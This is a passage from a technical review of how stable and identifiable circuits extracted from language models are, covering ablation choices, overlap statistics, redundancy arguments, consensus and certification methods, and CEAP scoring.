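Analysts sometimes disagree because they asked different questions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Replacing mean ablation with values from other prompts lowered it, and so did ablating components at every token position instead of only at those where the circuit gives them no role. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first. Researchers who started with a different procedure might have included different edges.

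A tiny transformer compiled from a known program shows why no single procedure is correct. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to the model's only working attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching the edge with values from another prompt changes nothing, and this method leaves the edge out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so that method includes the edge.

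ACDC did badly with corrupted activations in Conmy and colleagues' tests because their reference circuits assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the edges that matter under corrupted activations as the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly. For IOI, they argue that analysts should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next. Mean ablation, they argue, suits studying how the model selects between the names, taking as given that it will predict a name.

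### Changing everything at once

The most systematic test is Mahale's grid of seven extraction choices for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale pre-registered the analysis plan and decision thresholds before the main run. One of the seven scoring objectives in the software crashed every time, which left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations. A threshold rule then set the size of each circuit. For 8,279 combinations (52%), no circuit passed the rule, which left 7,561.

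The median overlap between two circuits is 0.04, the mean is 0.14, and only 1% of pairs overlap by more than 0.8. Differences in circuit size explain much of the low median. A third of the circuits have only 10 edges, while more than a quarter have 10,000. According to the published counts, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller one in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not overlap by more than 0.04 whichever edges they contained. The median therefore mainly shows that circuit size varies widely between reasonable settings. This variation is a serious problem, but a different one from selecting unrelated edges.

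Mahale also asked whether the disagreement would matter to a reader who only wants the gist. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of that kind, naming the dominant part of the model (early, middle or late layers) and the type of circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, produced for 41% of circuits, was that the behaviour is distributed and lies mostly in early layers. The next most common, produced for 28%, was that it is sparse and lies mostly in late layers.

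Much of this disagreement also comes from size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, leaving just the dominant layers, the rate of disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the extracted circuits carry some information about where the task happens, but it is limited. The 27% is an average over very different cases. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more all lead to the same statement because they cover so much of the model. Among circuits of any one size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the range a person might try to interpret, the rate is between 34% and 58%.

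The settings that most affect the circuit differ from those that most affect the statement. Mahale's structural analysis measures circuit size on a logarithmic scale, not which edges are present. The combination of ablation type and corrupted prompts accounts for 79% of the variance in that measure, and the metric accounts for 0.7%. The metric has the largest effect on the statement, and fixing it lowers the disagreement from 73% to 59%. Fixing any other single choice lowers it by about three percentage points or less, and fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, lowers it by only 0.1 points.

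Mahale infers that a regulator who standardised the ablation would achieve very little, which holds if nothing else is standardised. But size depends mostly on the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts, and holding size fixed removes most of the disagreement. Standardising both might therefore help much more than the one-at-a-time results suggest.

The grid covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from another family, but has not yet run it. The acceptance rule also discarded combinations very unevenly across metrics. Nearly all the combinations scored by comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, survived, compared with 22% of those scored by sufficiency, which measures how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves on its own. As a result, 52% of the surviving circuits come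 from a single metric, and another acceptance rule could have produced different averages. Like Méloux and colleagues, Mahale tested only gradient-based methods, so neither study shows how stable ACDC or mask learning would be. And since the grid includes seven types of ablation, some of its pairs disagree because the two circuits are answers to different questions, as Miller and colleagues found.

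### Why some extractions repeat

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) report much higher agreement in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. Their task tests whether a model predicts a person or a thing next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing, such as a storm. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B with three seeds, each selecting a different set of 500 prompt pairs. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models and reached the same faithfulness at the same size.

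Chance does not explain this overlap, since two random selections the size of the GPT-2 circuit would overlap by only about 0.06. But the circuits are large, with 7% to 13% of all edges in three of the models and 1.7% in Qwen. Large circuits can be easier to reproduce if they include every high-scoring edge, so that only weak edges vary.

Several features of the design probably helped. The seed changed only the prompts, while the method, ablation, metric and cut-off stayed the same. The prompts were also very alike. They all use one sentence template, and the original 20,000 pairs combine at most 200 nouns with 200 verbs, so two sets of 500 pairs contain mostly the same words in different combinations. Punzo and colleagues selected the 500 from pairs on which the model made the intended distinction by a clear margin, which removes the cases where the mechanism might work differently or fail.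 The average over a sample of 500 also has less than half the error of the average over a sample of 100.

The metric is also steadier than the usual IOI logit difference, which depends on just two names per prompt. This metric instead compares the average score of more than 400 nouns for people with that of more than 400 nouns for things, so a quirk of any one word has little effect.

Finally, Punzo and colleagues merged each component's connections to a head's query, key and value inputs into one connection, scored by the sum of their absolute scores. Suppose head 8.6 feeds the query of head 9.9 in one analysis and the value in another. These are different edges in Mahale's graph but the same edge in the merged graph, so the analyses agree after merging. Merging makes the result more repeatable but loses some detail about how the heads interact.

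The agreement fell when Punzo and colleagues changed the task slightly. They dropped the final "the" from the prompts and scored named people and things instead of common nouns. With the same method and models, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only 0.4 to 0.7. Redrawing similar prompts with three seeds would not have revealed this dependence on the target words. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95, but it uses a procedure designed to be stable.

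## If two circuits share few edges, do they compute different things?

When two analyses of one model select mostly different edges, they may have found two mechanisms, or one mechanism that many different sets of edges can reproduce. To tell which, we need to know how many answers the usual tests allow. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions permit only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation satisfies the same criteria.

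### Every explanation of a tiny network

GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits to list, so Méloux and colleagues used a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then looked for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. One study tested every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them made no errors. It then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1 (invented numbers). If outputs above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate, but if only outputs above 0.7 count as 1, it is an AND gate. A reading was valid only if the neurons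 that depend on it also made sense as gates. Even with this restriction, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and search for the neurons that carry it out. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two algorithms compute different intermediate values. To test whether certain neurons hold such a value, an analyst patches in their activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different ways of assigning their intermediate values to neurons in total.

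These counts exaggerate the variety somewhat. A circuit with one superfluous edge added counts as a second circuit, and XOR has only four noiseless inputs, so matching its behaviour rules out very few circuits. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

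Training a network on up to four gates at once lowered the number of explanations, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. A language model performs many tasks, so we can't use the counts from toy networks to predict how many explanations one task will have.

In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists can use either of two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. But having several explanations matters a lot to anyone who compares circuits, because the same network performing the same task can yield two perfect circuits with different edges.

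### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and should then continue with the target. The rule doesn't depend on which words appear, so they varied only how common the words are in the models' public training text. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that draws on all four. For each model and condition, they generated three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 prompt sets).

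The table shows the average overlap between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands. The last column gives the overlap expected by chance, calculated as k / (2N − k) from the average circuit size.

| Model | Edges kept | Same band | Different bands | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.183 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.066 |
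| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.023 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.014 |

Changing the band lowers the overlap by 0.013 to 0.032. This drop is statistically reliable in every model, but most of the disagreement also appears when extraction is repeated within one band. An analyst who extracted only one circuit per band from Pythia-1.4B would find that the circuits share little more than a third of their edges, and might report that the model has separate circuits for rare and common words.

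If that were true, a circuit should work well only on its own band. In the four larger models, circuits answer 88% to 96% of prompts correctly on their own band and 86% to 95% on the others. (Pythia-70M is poor at the task even when intact.) Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how well the edges outside the shared part of the circuits transfer. Edges that all five conditions select form what they call the universal core. They added the band-specific edges of band b to this core and measured the gain in accuracy on each band:

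gain on a band = accuracy with core and added edges − accuracy with core alone

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on band b

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges help every band equally, and 0% means that on average they don't help the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 on other conditions and 0.756 on the band itself, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

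Bayat Makou and colleagues define "band-specific" edges as those selected in a single condition, and report that these edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in all five models, the gains on the band's own prompts equal, to two decimals, the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. The numbers make more sense if the test added every edge outside the universal core, including many that other bands also select. Transfer efficiency would then mostly restate how well whole circuits work on other bands. That is still good evidence that the circuits can stand in for one another, but not separate evidence about edges unique to one band.

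The universal core, meaning the edges selected in all five conditions, achieves 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Edges selected in at least three conditions do much better, closing at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Requiring unanimity excludes an edge if even one extraction produced a different route, so the universal core can be small even when the circuits share a large mechanism. The edges selected in only one condition look mostly like noise, since 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the universal edges.

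In Pythia-1.4B, however, an analyst could not replace one band's circuit with another's without losing accuracy. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges that the others use. Rare words are also harder for the circuits in general.

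A small advantage on the circuit's own band, 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, also remained in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to ablating with values from corrupted prompts, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation leaves the three largest models unable to do the task, so an advantage could hardly appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger (0.05 to 0.07) but not statistically significant. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

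### Swapping internal states

Transfer tests compare outputs, so to compare internal states, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band and pasted it into a prompt from another, using the full model. They then checked whether the model produced the target word of the prompt that supplied the activations. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

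This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The best layer was the last one in two of these models and the third from last in the other two. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so a successful swap may show only that the bands store the answer in the same form. The model could still have computed it in different ways.

The bands do differ in how late the prediction settles. When Bayat Makou and colleagues read off a provisional prediction after every layer, it settled 78% to 90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way through for common ones. The researchers don't know why. The circuits show the same delay, so two circuits can pass every transfer test even though their predictions settle at different depths.

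### Would the tests notice two real mechanisms?

To check that their methods could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines which rule applies. Under the first rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a query token and copies the token that followed it. Under the second, it ignores the prompt and recalls the answer from a table it memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not recall, and removing the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse. This confirmed, without any circuit extraction, that the two rules depend on different parts of the network.

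They then ran the same procedure on those six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. They were right on 58% of the other rule's prompts, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. Transfer efficiency was −0.06.

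So circuits with an overlap of 0.21 implemented different mechanisms in these models, while circuits with an overlap of 0.37 appear to implement the same mechanism in Pythia-1.4B. The raw overlaps are too close to distinguish the two cases with confidence. Subtracting chance separates them better, at 0.07 and 0.35, but the transfer test is much clearer, because accuracy collapses in the first case and falls by only about two percentage points in the second.

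The control is an easy case because one rule is in the attention heads and the other is in the MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their components and differ only in what those components transmit. They might also use the same edges at different token positions. These circuits don't specify token positions, so a transferred circuit keeps each edge at every position and could work on both kinds of prompt even if the mechanisms differ.

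The way an analyst runs a circuit can also hide differences. The results above come from keeping only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For example, if a circuit contains the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9, this looser evaluation also lets head 8.6 influence every other later component. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core both ways. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was 0.12 with only the selected edges and about 0.97 with every outgoing edge of their source nodes. The increase ranged from 0.22 to 0.85 across the five models. The looser evaluation also makes any two circuits with the same source nodes identical, so a transfer test between them cannot fail.

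Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the bands matched for word length, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. They also tried EAP-IG on the copying task, where it selected quite different edges from ACDC, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60. At ACDC's circuit sizes, the EAP-IG circuits answered only 2% to 24% of prompts correctly and had no consistent advantage on their own band. Circuits large enough to recover at least half of the model's accuracy had a small advantage of 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points.

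They conclude that ACDC picks one of many workable sets of edges. They do not determine whether the model runs several independent pathways or a single computation that still works after many different prunings.

### Searching for circuits that avoid each other

The Pythia circuits still have a substantial part in common. Chen and colleagues looked for working circuits with as little in common as possible. They used mask learning with zero ablation. After finding one circuit, R, they searched again with an extra penalty:

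loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

The fidelity term favours right answers, the sparsity term favours small circuits, and the completeness term favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. The λs weight the penalties. The quantity σ(lₑ) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the search currently favours keeping edge e, so reusing any edge of R adds a penalty. |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph.

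This search produced the two perfectly accurate IOI circuits that share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On the other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

These pairs show that alternative circuits with low overlap exist, but not how often an ordinary extraction would find one, because the search penalises overlap. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and changed only the random seed, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%, and pairs on the other tasks overlapped by 20% to 26%. Two random sets of 1,000 edges would overlap by 1.6%.

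Chen and colleagues also ran the IOI search 20 times without the penalty. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared at least once, only 20 appeared in every run. They infer from this that the runs do not converge on a common core. But an edge with a 90% chance of being selected in each run would appear in all 20 runs only 12% of the time. The Pythia circuits show that the edges most extractions share can be sufficient even when the edges they all share are not.

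These circuits also have to reproduce only a little of the model's behavior. A circuit counts as correct if it scores the right name above the wrong one, even if it doesn't match the size of the model's preference or any of its other predictions. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues with two objectives. When the objective rewarded only the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.064. When it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution, the figure was 0.34. Chen and colleagues suspect that matching the whole distribution retains edges unrelated to the task and makes the method seem more stable than it is. Alternatively, the narrower objective may admit circuits that get the right answer in a way the full model does not.

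One of their own examples supports this second reading. By intersecting many circuits and then searching exhaustively, they found three edges that get 86.7% of IOI prompts right with everything else set to zero. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of whatever name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, its query and key inputs are zero, so it probably attends equally to all positions and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it occurs. The circuit would then solve the task by counting names, choosing "Mary" because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely.

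Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active together in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their ablations make this doubtful, at least if it means that each circuit could perform the task alone inside the working model. Removing the edges of the 1,158-edge IOI circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere with the other circuit, which performed perfectly only when everything else was ablated. The completeness term also steers the search towards circuits whose removal causes such a drop.

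### Why there might be so many

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that circuits with low overlap should be common. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is a sum over its edges. Consider all circuits with s edges, evaluated on D scores in total (the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt). If no edge changes any score by more than B, each sum lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into cells of width δ gives at most

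(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells

If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their effects differ by at most δ on every score. With enough circuits per cell, some pair in the same cell must also share few edges. If the model's answer outscores every alternative by more than twice the total error, the error cannot change the answer.

The argument has two gaps. Two circuits in the same cell resemble each other, but both could be far from the full model. Chen and colleagues assume that they are close to it rather than deriving this from the counting. The counting condition is also hard to meet. Their proof treats each component's output as one edge, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most 2^156 circuits. The formula allows at least 2^D cells, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits share a cell once D reaches 156, for example with one logit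 difference on each of 156 prompts. The graph in their experiments has 32,491 edges and therefore many more possible circuits, but there the effect of one edge depends on which others are present, so a simple sum is less realistic. The evidence for redundancy in GPT-2 small therefore comes from the searches.

### Circuits that make different mistakes

The IOI circuits that Mahale extracted agree on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.015). Kappa stays between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, even as accuracy rises from 51% to 95%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

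Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agree on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the difference could be due to these circuits' higher accuracy. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples. At 96% accuracy, they agree on 92%. The observed range is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so the kappa for the Pythia circuits could also be close to zero. These are averages over many circuits, and a proper comparison needs a kappa for each pair, but the raw agreement figures give no reason to think the two sets of circuits behave differently.

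The sets also differ in how the circuits were extracted and how accurate they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method, ablation and threshold fixed within each model, and nearly all of their circuits retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied all three, and the ten-edge circuits that make up a third of his set do little better than chance. Random guesses have a kappa of zero with each other whatever mechanism the model uses, so pairs of these ten-edge circuits are uninformative.

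GPT-2 small almost never ranks the wrong name higher, so when a circuit with 95% accuracy fails, the ablation is usually responsible. The replacement values raise or lower each prompt's result, and different ablations shift it in different directions. Two circuits that contain the same mechanism could therefore fail on unrelated prompts, as circuits with different mechanisms would, so kappa alone cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

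Differences in prompts could also lower kappa. Mahale's grid has five prompt samples, one per seed, and two sets of templates, and only about a tenth of all pairs share both. If the calculation matched answers by their position in each list, most comparisons would involve different sentences, and kappa would be near zero for that reason alone. Mahale does not give a separate figure for pairs that share their prompts.

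A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could run circuits of similar size, each right at least 90% of the time, on the same sentences with the same kind of ablation, then run each circuit again with replacement values from different corrupted prompts. Kappa between a circuit's two runs measures how well it agrees with itself, and two circuits with the same mechanism should not be expected to agree more than that. If a typical circuit has a kappa of 0.05 both with itself and with other circuits, ablation noise accounts for the errors. If it has 0.6 with itself but still only 0.05 with others, the circuits respond to different things in the prompt. Correlating the logit differences would be more sensitive than kappa because it uses every prompt, not only the few on which a circuit fails.

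Finding out what the circuits respond to requires prompts on which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers. For the three-edge circuit, one could add a second mention of Mary: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was thirsty, so John gave the drink to". Each name now occurs twice, so a circuit that counts names can't distinguish them, and its accuracy should fall to about 50%. If the circuit still favors "Mary", it must be using something else.

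## Can repetition or certification make a circuit stable?

If one model contains many workable circuits, an analyst may still want a procedure that returns the same one each time. Researchers have tried repeating the extraction and keeping the parts that recur, adding a mathematical guarantee to that selection, and reducing noise in the scores used to choose parts.

### Keeping the parts that recur

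Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, turns repetition into a score for each edge. The analyst extracts B circuits under different settings and computes

s(e) = number of circuits that contain edge e / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the core, also called the strict consensus. Parekh calls edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 contingent, and treats the rest as noise. Here are five invented extractions for the running IOI prompt:

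| Edge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 to output | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Head 8.6 to query of 9.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Induction head to value of 8.6 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 0.6 |
| Duplicate-token head to value of 8.6 | no | yes | no | no | yes | 0.4 |
| First MLP block to value of 9.9 | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.2 |

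The strict consensus contains only the top two edges, and it can't do the task because head 8.6 needs the signal that "John" is repeated. Every run included a source for that signal, but the source varied between runs. A majority vote keeps the induction head and drops the duplicate-token head as noise, and another five runs could easily reverse that.

Strict consensus has had mixed results on real circuits. For the ACDC circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, a majority vote preserved far more accuracy than a unanimous one. But when Chen and colleagues intersected many IOI circuits, the 11 remaining edges were enough to get more than 90% of prompts right.

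Parekh's experiments vary much less than five separate extractions would. Parekh builds one attribution graph per prompt, with learned features as its nodes, and prunes it with different cut-offs for nodes and edges, keeping the model, prompt and attribution method fixed. (A blog post by Parekh, in *The Parliament in the Model*, describes varying the method and the examples too, but the paper's experiments do not.) Even so, nine combinations of cut-offs produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

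If each cut-off is stricter than the last, every circuit sits inside the previous one, and the consensus is just the strictest circuit. This happened on all 70 prompts when Parekh used three nested settings. Crossing the cut-offs, by pairing a lenient one for nodes with a strict one for edges and vice versa, makes this less common. With nine crossed settings, the consensus matched a single circuit on only 8 of the 70 prompts. Parekh also reports that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. That ratio matches the figures for three settings, where the consensus holds 2.5% of the edges, so it may largely reflect the strictest cut-off.

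The evidence that core edges matter more than the others is mixed. When Parekh patched the core's nodes with activations from a prompt with a different answer, the output moved towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in the union. But an edge's stability score was only weakly correlated with the effect of ablating it (0.29), and on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus retained no more of the total edge weight than randomly chosen edges from the union.

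A high score means only that an edge survived the settings the analyst chose. If those settings were five nearly identical cut-offs, almost every edge would score high. Mahale warns that analytic flexibility can lead to unfounded claims of stability in this way.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts instead. In their competition entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, they resampled the prompts ten times and kept only edges whose EAP-IG scores had a consistent sign. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. On validation data, the filter raised CPR, which rewards performance on the task, in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of the six it made the circuits' behaviour less like the full model's. Other entrants combined two or more extraction methods (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared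 Task*, 2025), and researchers similarly pool features from several SAEs. Each of these approaches protects only against changes in the setting that the analyst varied.

### A guarantee against edits to the data

The method in *Certified Circuits* works with any extraction algorithm and any set of examples, D:

1. Delete each example from D at random, with probability p.
2. Extract a circuit from the examples that remain.
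3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compute each part's vote, the share of circuits that contain it.
4. Keep a part if its vote is reliably above a threshold τ, and reject it if the share of circuits without it is reliably above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the part out of the final circuit.

The theorem concerns the parts that the method has kept or rejected. With a confidence of at least 1 − α (99.9% in the experiments), the decision on such a part stays the same for every dataset D′ that an analyst can reach from D by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions. In symbols, if A(u, D) is the decision on part u,

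A(u, D′) = A(u, D) whenever the edit distance between D and D′ is at most r

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. An edited example can affect a circuit only if it survives the random deletion. With probability pʳ, the deletion removes all r edited examples, and then D and D′ yield the same circuit. The vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A part that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

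For photographs, the default settings are τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula then gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a single edit to a set of 50 images.

The theorem states that the decision survives the edits, but the proof shows only that a part's majority does. With the same numbers, one edit could lower a vote from 0.951 to 0.551. That is still a majority, but it is well below 0.95, so a second analyst who applied the same rule to the edited dataset might abstain. Parts on which the method abstained have no guarantee, and an edit could move some of them into the circuit.

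A higher deletion rate gives a larger r. With 100 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small, τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guarantee covers nine edits. For Greater-Than and a harder version of IOI, *Certified Circuits* reports guarantees of 42 to 59 edits, using p = 0.99. But at that rate, an average of only one prompt in 100 survives, and 37% of draws are empty. A part can then pass a threshold of 0.85 or more only if the software selects it in some of the empty draws or discards those draws. In the first case, some of the votes don't depend on the prompts. In the second, the sampling no longer matches the theorem's assumptions. The guarantee for nine edits doesn't have this problem, because fewer than 1% of its draws are empty.

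In image classifiers, repeated runs across 40 seeds and 100 classes of photographs overlapped by 0.973 on average, and by more than 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. The seed controlled only which images each draw deleted from a fixed set of 50 per class. With 1,000 draws, a vote near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so only parts with votes very close to the threshold can cross it between runs. The result shows that 1,000 draws are enough to settle the vote on those images, but not what would happen with 50 new photographs per class.

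Certified circuits were also more accurate. For the classifier ResNet-101, they correctly classified 95% of photographs of their own class, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits about twice the size and 78% for the full network. A circuit that outscores its own model by that much isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. The test also used only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

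The guarantee applies to small changes in the dataset. Rewording all 100 prompts would count as 100 edits, more than any guarantee reported for GPT-2 small covers. Researchers still choose the extraction algorithm, ablation, metric and cut-off, and changing any of these produces a new vote with a new guarantee.

### A less noisy score

Wu and colleagues trace part of the variation in EAP-IG to the way it averages gradients. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total movement from the corrupted prompt to the clean one by the average gradient. Their own method, CEAP, works step by step:

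CEAP score = sum over steps of (movement in that step × gradient at that step)

The two scores agree if the activation moves at a constant rate. They differ if it moves furthest where the output doesn't depend on it, as in this example adapted from their proof. The path has three steps.

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient in each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
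| Actual change in the output | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG score | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| CEAP score | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |

Edge A makes most of its movement in the second step, where it has no effect. EAP-IG credits that movement anyway and ranks A above B. CEAP recovers both effects exactly. (The published proof gives EAP-IG scores three times as large, but the ranking is the same.)

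Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges by their patching effects whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions. Later layers of a transformer mix the contributions of earlier ones, so the ranking there is approximate. Even a correct ranking may not be repeatable, because Méloux and colleagues found that exact patching effects vary from prompt to prompt, and no formula for estimating those effects can remove that variation.

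To test repeatability, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and extracted a circuit from each. They did this for subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, keeping each template separate. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another about as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP can therefore make a circuit more stable when prompts are redrawn from the same template, but the analyst still has to choose the ablation, metric and cut-off.

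Neither repetition nor certification protects a circuit against rephrasing of the prompt. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits. For example, the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" had a Jaccard overlap of 0.126 with the circuit from "The teachers the parent", compared with about 0.01 by chance. When they ran the second prompt through the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the wrong verb form. Circuits from single prompts are noisy, but this reversal is hard to reconcile with one shared mechanism. If the templates do use different mechanisms, a better score will only separate them more clearly.

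Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models, which are trained with most of their weights at zero, use the same circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks, circuits from different templates overlapped by 0.21 to 0.34 in the sparse models and by 0.37 to 0.38 in the dense ones, so sparsity did not make the circuits more consistent across templates.

They regard a third kind of variation as mostly harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can have an extreme faithfulness score on a single prompt, because the score is the circuit's response divided by the full model's. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the faithfulness is 11, although the two differ by only 0.1. Summing the responses over all prompts before dividing avoids this.

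### The same answer every time, among many

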